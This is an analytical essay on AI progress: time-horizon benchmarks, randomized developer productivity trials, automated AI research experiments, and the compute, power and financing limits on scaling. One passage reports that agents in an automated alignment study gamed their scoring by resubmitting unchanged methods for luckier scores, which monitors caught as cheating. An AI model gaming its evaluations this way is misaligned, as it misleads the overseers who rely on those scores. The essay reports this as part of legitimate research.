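The models did worse than people at rating the arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

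So judgment has improved, but these labels can't be used to calculate a doubling time because there is no fixed distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above". A design can also apparently pass a minimum standard without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI has a related concern that the acceleration it found may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check.

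Research can still be hard when its results are easy to check. METR also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can check an improvement by timing the run. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements.

In the test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive*, six models started from the March 2026 record and could each spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

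METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. It also calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on people and spending on AI produce the same improvement. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best agents produced more improvement than people for the same money only on small budgets.

The human estimate is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind past improvements. The interviews suggest why the agents struggled. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work, so choosing what to try is a large part of the skill. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. The newer models did make some progress, unlike the older ones.

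### From more code to more results

Success on individual tasks also doesn't measure how much more work an organisation finishes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

At the upper end, activity was 2.8 times as high and releases were 1.3 times as high, so there was more than twice as much activity per release. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and make the parts work together. Some of the extra code may also improve products without adding to the number of releases. The flat downloads are harder to interpret, since people don't need more apps just because developers can write them faster.

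OpenAI's records show a similar contrast between activity and results. Agents did the equivalent of 0.5 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in May and 5.7 by October. In October, the median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September, and use at the 90th percentile cost $23,000.

Over a longer period, progress in OpenAI's models has been much steadier. The models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, according to iXBT. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two come from different versions of the index. Most of the period since August 2025 also came before the surge in agent use, and research done in October can only affect models that come out later. So the comparison rules out a large effect on the average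 pace so far, but it can't show what the recent surge will do.

People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are recollections from a few people, who may find it hard to say where an idea came from.

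The same staff said they value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Nobody had to make the trade, so these answers are weak evidence. But unaided success rates do understate how useful agents are to someone who supervises them. A researcher who starts four independent attempts at a task with a 46% success rate has a 91% chance of at least one success. That helps only if the researcher can tell which attempt worked, and the attempts are often not independent, since METR found that models fail some tasks every time.

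### Is the gap growing?

Naam also uses OpenAI's figures for June to October to argue that the gap is growing every month. The calculation below roughly checks this claim using OpenAI's published success rates for March and October. It assumes the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws a logistic curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month.

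| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6x | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3x | 19 months |

METR's 3.6-month doubling time would have produced growth of 3.8x over those seven months. On this calculation the gap did widen, by about 1.5x at the 50% threshold and 3x at the 80% threshold. Most of the improvement was on long tasks, which makes the curve flatter and leaves the 80% point almost where it was. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment.)

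The 80% horizon is more than three doublings below the shorter group of tasks, so a small error in either success rate changes it a lot. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would have been about 6 minutes. The doubling times would then be 3.6 months at the 50% threshold and 4.5 months at the 80% threshold, and the gap would hardly have grown. An error of two percentage points would not be unusual in a sample of 300 tasks. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would give a much more reliable estimate.

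Small differences in the growth rate have large effects later. The next table starts from Naam's figures of 16 minutes and 33x and assumes the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time of the 80% horizon on real tasks | Gap after one year | Time until the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33x | 18 months |
| 5 months | 63x | 2 years |
| 19 months | 215x | Almost 8 years |

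One of the two main replies to Naam is that staff give agents harder tasks as models improve, so the measured horizon rises more slowly than the models' ability. OpenAI could test this by keeping a sample of the tasks researchers delegated in March, along with the files and instructions, and running each new model on it. If newer models did much better on that sample than the published rates suggest, the shift to harder tasks would be hiding progress. If they did no better, Naam's case would be stronger.

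The other reply is that real work follows benchmarks with a lag, and the benchmark horizon at 80% success also grew slowly for a time. The record was 20 minutes in spring 2025 and 25 minutes with GPT-5 that August, and The Decoder reports 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 late in the year. Then Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1 hour in February 2026, and Mythos Preview 4 hours that spring. METR revised its tasks in between, which probably explains part of the jump.

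If the lag were a constant 18 months, OpenAI's agents would now be entering that slow period. Their 80% horizon on real tasks should stay under half an hour until about the middle of 2027, then reach an hour around August and 4 hours around October. If the horizon is still close to 16 minutes at the end of 2027, a constant lag can't be the explanation.

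## Experiments on how much AI speeds up research and engineering

OpenAI's success rates measure how often agents finish a task, but not how long the task would have taken without them. Staff can only guess at that, and a trend line can't separate the effect of AI from that of new hires or more computing power. A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of AI by randomly choosing which tasks people may use it for, so that the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard on average. Any difference in completion time larger than chance would produce is then due to AI.

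### METR's first developer trial

Early experiments suggested large gains. The best-known figure comes from GitHub's own researchers, who found that developers finished a task 55% faster with the company's coding assistant, Copilot. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), that figure comes from one two-hour exercise in which 95 developers built a web server. Building a basic server is a standard programming task, so the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

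Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a more realistic test for METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into more pieces or writing longer code.

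The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Across 246 tasks, $S$ was 19%, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The raw difference was 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the analysis used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

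The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted 38% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, making them 1.25 times as fast. They were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. This is one reason METR gives staff surveys so little weight.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that their expertise was part of the reason. The result is therefore compatible with large gains for people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

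### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Period | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
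| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the returning developers went from being slower with AI to being about 1.2 times as fast with it. But both newer confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because participants avoided working without AI. Some developers declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they had left out work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

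Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, AI appears to save 5% of the time. Over all ten, it cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. Others ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

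METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gave more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers that seemed to benefit most, to see how much larger the effect could be. With assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, the estimated speed-up rose from 6% to 20%, though reweighting cannot account for tasks that nobody submitted.

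The alternatives METR is considering have their own drawbacks. Assigning everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing their tasks, but they would no longer be working on their own projects. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would also make people more likely to refuse to take part and make a real effect harder to detect. METR's other option is a short, intensive trial with higher pay.

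Completion time also doesn't capture delays that appear later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a more recent user study, concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Someone who finishes a task faster without understanding the code may lose time on later tasks.

### A training program that runs 52 times as fast

Developers can avoid the selection problem by giving every new model the same task. Anthropic gives each model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

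This is strong evidence of progress on well-specified engineering, but Anthropic warns against treating 52x as a real-world training speed-up. The possible gain depends on how wasteful the original program is. A program that uses 2% of a chip's capacity can become 50 times as fast on the same chip, but one that already uses half can at most double in speed. In METR's NanoGPT test, where volunteers had already removed most of the waste, the best agent gained only about 1.5%.

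Faster code also speeds up only part of a research project. If training runs take up half of a project's calendar time, running them 52 times as fast shortens the whole project by just under half. The overall pace then depends on the steps that haven't sped up, which is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found the same bottleneck, although their study was observational, not randomized. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that developers produced 30% more code with AI, but the average review time rose from 7 days to 10.5. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in finished software.

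Anthropic has also tried to test research judgment. It took 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher was about to go down an unproductive path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

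The test favours Claude because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one decision in five, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion about 29% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, since every model was tested on the same moments.

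### Automated researchers with a score to improve

More ambitious experiments give agents a whole research problem. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

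Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied a similar approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes on one chip per attempt. The agents could build on each other's results.

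The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that goes from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even a single benchmark. The evaluation also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

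The agents improved the target behaviour in all ten cases, though often only partially. In follow-up runs on flattery, for example, they closed roughly 17% to 29% of the gap, depending on the set-up. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 per agent per hour, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for a human who used the full eight hours.

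The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors of about two points, the luckiest would appear about five points better than it was. Some agents tried to exploit these errors by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the monitors caught among 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that the agents find.

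In another part of the study, which made a fairer comparison, the researchers ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so human guidance at the start added little on these problems. But the agents could abandon the human idea, and agents in both groups had read the same published human research.

### Agents with only a question

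*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no score to optimize. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data faces data unlike its training data. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for chips to write a publishable paper on each. The original authors then graded the results.

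They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without help, repairing crashed machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing reproducible results. Their initial ideas resembled those the authors had started with, but the agents discarded promising ideas after small, weak tests and never returned to them. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

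The agents also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than designing a better study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding tool, and saw most of the same failures. This model had the opposite budgeting problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

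Two papers are too few to establish a success rate. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators predicted a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, both would fail about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). The very low scores are more informative, but the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Some of the study's core team were also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, a bias they disclose.

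The study also has no human control group. The original authors spent months on their papers, and nobody checked what a good researcher could do with the same question in six days. Because the study tested agents working alone, it can't show how much agents would speed up a researcher who steered them away from bad decisions.

### What the difference in results means

Claude Opus 4.8 was the model behind both the successful safety methods and the rejected papers, so model strength can't explain the difference. The set-ups differed in several ways:

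| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise a fixed score | Answer a question well enough to publish |
| Feedback | A reliable score for each attempt | AI reviews of uncertain quality |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per problem | One final paper per question |
| Human comparison | Ideas that researchers couldn't revise | The standard expected of a conference paper |

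The most likely explanation is that agents with a trustworthy score can make many poor choices and keep the few good ones, whereas the agents writing papers had to recognise for themselves when an approach had failed. But the goals also differed in difficulty, so these studies can't isolate the effect of feedback.

Better automatic reviewers might turn some open-ended research into work that can be scored automatically. The AI reviewer's consistent rejections in Kirgis's study are encouraging, but it had no good paper to review, so nobody knows whether it could recognise one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that flawed research could also be accepted, because on tasks that are hard to supervise, research can look compelling while containing systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice.

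All these results go out of date quickly. At a doubling time of four months, METR's time horizon has grown about 27-fold in the 19 months since the middle of its first developer trial, so the 19% slowdown is very weak evidence about current tools. By August 2026, the date on Kirgis and colleagues' paper, Claude Opus 5 had already replaced the model they tested. Findings that a model failed at a task go out of date sooner than findings that it succeeded, because a newer model may succeed where an older one failed but will rarely lose an ability. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may hold longer, since it doesn't depend only on the model.

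Anthropic can track progress on its training-code task because it gives every model the same program. Kirgis's method is harder to repeat because one of the two papers is now public, so a newer model could look up the answer. Measuring how fast models improve at open-ended research would require new, unpublished questions each time, and enough of them to tell whether the models had improved or the questions had become easier.

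## Accounts of compute, power and money

Researchers who work faster with AI still need chips to test their ideas and train their models. Growth in training compute has driven much of the past gain in capabilities, and it is easier to forecast than research progress because it depends on factories, power lines and loans that outsiders can count.

### What multiplies in a training run

Five factors determine how much compute goes into a training run:

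$$C = M \times e \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $M$ is the dollar value of the chips the developer buys or rents, and $e$ is the number of operations per second each dollar buys. For this run, $s$ is the share of the chips used, $u$ is the fraction of their top speed they achieve (utilization), and $t$ is the run's length in seconds.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so at full speed the chips would have delivered about 10²⁶ FLOP. The run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% utilization.

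| Factor | Recent figures | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Growing 3x a year at OpenAI, 4x at Anthropic | Depends on revenue and investors |
| Computing power per dollar | Growing about 1.3x a year | Continues as long as chips improve |
| Share given to final training runs | About 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 | At most 10x, with nothing left for experiments |
| Utilization | 40% for Llama 3.1 | At most 2.5x |
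| Length of run | Growing 1.2x a year since 2010 | About 5x, from 72 days to a year |

Only spending and chip improvement can keep multiplying for many years. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's speed, but a developer can make that switch only once. Even the gains from better chips can stall for a company that rents them. Rental prices usually fall about 30% a year, but Todd notes that they rose by 30% in early 2026.

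Training runs are unlikely to last more than a year because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later. Utilization, the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves, may fall. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that utilization is 15% to 35% in pretraining and considerably lower in reinforcement learning. They also found that final runs accounted for 12% of R&D compute spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

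OpenAI's data-centre capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Because chips also improved, its computing power grew faster, by about 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplying by 1.2 to account for longer training runs gives 4.8x, close to the trend for the largest language-model runs, which Epoch AI puts at about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x). The periods differ, so the match may be partly luck. Once runs stop getting longer and their share of the chips stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the developer's stock of chips.

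No good public estimate shows whether the trend continued in 2026. The largest training run of known size is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025. METR has seen Anthropic's training figures, but they remain private. If the trend held, the largest run in November 2026 would be about 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware for such a run exists. By March, Anthropic and Amazon had a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of 690,000 H100s. A site that size would deliver about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has used a whole site for a single training run.

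### Growth by taking a larger share

The largest developers' use of compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than this as long as other users still have compute that they can take over. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

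That headroom would run out in about three and a half years if two companies with a combined 20% share of the world's compute quadrupled theirs every year while the world's supply grew 2.5x a year. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the world's supply to quadruple every year too. With chips improving 1.3x a year, capital spending would have to triple every year.

Spending shows no sign of slowing yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

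### Power, chips and delay

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, which would produce a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. It concluded that such a run would probably be feasible, and that power would limit growth first, followed by chips. Compute kept growing at that rate for at least another year, since Grok 4's training compute almost exactly matches 4x annual growth from GPT-4.

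| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, estimated in 2024 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Capacity has grown faster than the study's central projection |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Supply has grown faster than the study's range |
| Delay between training steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | Long reinforcement-learning tasks may lower this limit |

**Power.** Llama's run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but in the study's projection it would use chips four times as efficient, compute with 8-bit numbers and last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or close to 6 GW. US power stations produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. Later projections are similar or higher. A joint study by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI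 put the largest runs in 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

Time is a bigger obstacle to expanding the power supply than money. Paying for gas plants would have added only about 20% to the cost of the chips in 2024, and would add about 40% by 2030. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transformers can take two years to arrive. US projects recently waited five years on average for a grid connection, and a new transmission line takes about ten.

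Even so, AI's power supply in the US has probably grown faster than the study's central projection, in which US data centres go from 3 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. At a constant growth rate, that implies about 8 GW by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide figure in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, and Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. On that assumption, the US probably has more than 8 GW. The study also projected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and New Carlisle has already reached about 1.1 GW.

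Growth in the computing power of the largest single site may now be entering a lull. That record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's June 2026 schedule had SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 reaching the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and no larger site until Google's Goodnight reaches 2 million in October 2027. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would be 4.9 million by then. Developers can still enlarge a training run by spreading it over several sites, and Meta and OpenAI each had a site due to reach about a million in October or November 2026. Late construction is already affecting spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

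**Chips and memory.** The study calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. A single developer might get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need around 100 million. The main shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor. Producing the processors was less of a constraint. Given these limits, the study expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

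Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If cumulative sales keep growing 2.5x a year, they will pass 100 million in late 2027. The study's range counts physical chips, and each new generation does more work per chip, so the two growth rates aren't fully comparable. Supply can also jump when a new generation arrives. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

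Memory may still be a bottleneck. It accounts for 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Rising memory prices could explain the increase, but so could newer chips that carry more memory.

Delay limits the size of a training run because each step has to finish before the next can start. Suppose a developer spreads a run over data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and sharing the results of each step takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. That allows about 240 million steps in 300 days. If each step processes 60 million tokens, the run can cover about 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with parameters and data in balance. This is 300 times the size of the 2030 run. Delays inside each data centre set a tighter limit, but even the low estimate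 of that limit is 15 times the 2030 run, or almost two years of growth at 5x a year.

Moving the data takes longer than the signal delay. A model with 16 trillion parameters would need about five seconds per step to move its data through a single 2024 network switch, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can add more switches and fibres, which according to the study is cheap compared with the chips.

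These calculations suit pretraining better than reinforcement learning on long tasks. If each attempt at a task takes eight hours, a 90-day run can fit only 270 consecutive rounds of attempts. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

### What growth of 77% a year would cost

Fitzgerald puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware (2026) counted about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Five more years at that rate would give

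$$725 \text{ billion} \times 1.77^5 \approx 12.6 \text{ trillion dollars}$$

or roughly a tenth of world output. The table compares this with the forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers the largest cloud companies and has a higher figure for 2026.

| Year | Spending if it grows 77% a year | Vanguard | Growth in AI compute on Vanguard's figures |
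|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 2.5x (assumed) |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 2.1x |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 1.7x |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 1.5x |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 1.5x |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | | |

The last column is a rough calculation, which assumes that the world's AI compute follows this spending, that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, and that no chips are retired. If spending stayed flat, compute would still grow, but by 2029 it would take about 20 months to double, compared with nine months now.

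Analysts have been bad at forecasting this spending even a few months ahead. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The flat line after 2027 may therefore be a poor guide to what companies will do. Some plans are far above it. SpaceX intends to raise its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

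A more immediate constraint is that the companies have run out of spare cash. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' capital spending rose 93% to $497 billion, while their operating cash flow rose 24% to $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the third quarter, spending exceeded operating cash flow by about $27 billion. Epoch AI had extrapolated that spending would overtake operating cash flow in that quarter for the four companies plus Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

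If operating cash keeps growing 24% a year and spending grows 77%, the four companies will need about $460 billion of outside money in 2027 and $1.25 trillion in 2028. For comparison, they and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion, and Meta $95 billion. Investors are uneasy, and the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their results in late October. However, Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, according to the Business Standard editorial *AI capex boom* (2026).

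AI revenue is growing faster than the four companies' spending, but from a much lower base. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If that revenue then tripled every year while the four companies' spending grew 77% a year, it would catch up in under four years, at about $6 trillion a year. Tripling would bring AI revenue to the size of today's world economy in about six years, by You and Bye's calculation, but they don't consider that a reasonable forecast. Either revenue growth slows before then, or AI transforms the economy.

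The companies may be able to finance hardware after their own cash runs out, because lenders will fund it against future payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Suppliers agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Lenders charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75% on the riskiest $4.5 billion, which had no such protection. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But the study came out before the October sell-off, and loans that depend on suppliers' guarantees could become scarce if investors lost confidence in the suppliers too.

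### Reinforcement learning as a one-off boost

Reinforcement learning used only a small part of training compute when OpenAI built o1 and o3, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. They can't keep doing so once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget.

If performance rises steadily with each doubling of reinforcement-learning compute, slowing that compute's growth from 10x a year to 3x, the growth rate of the budget, would cut reinforcement learning's yearly contribution by about half, because compute would double 1.6 times a year instead of 3.3. Pretraining compute also grows more slowly while reinforcement learning's share of the budget is rising. If that share goes from 1% to 50%, pretraining ends up with about half the compute it would have had, a loss of seven or eight months of growth at 3x a year.

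The timing is unclear because no leading developer has published this share for its 2026 models. METR's November estimate, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet. Better methods could hide a slowdown by getting more out of each unit of compute. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to new kinds of tasks rather than pushing further on mathematics and code.

### Paying more for each answer

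Scores also rise when a model uses more compute per answer. Toby Ord argues that recent progress has depended heavily on this, and that it creates a lasting cost. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over millions of users, but every answer adds a new computing cost.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's reasoning. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, reinforcement learning would need roughly 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so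 the gains from training also require more inference.

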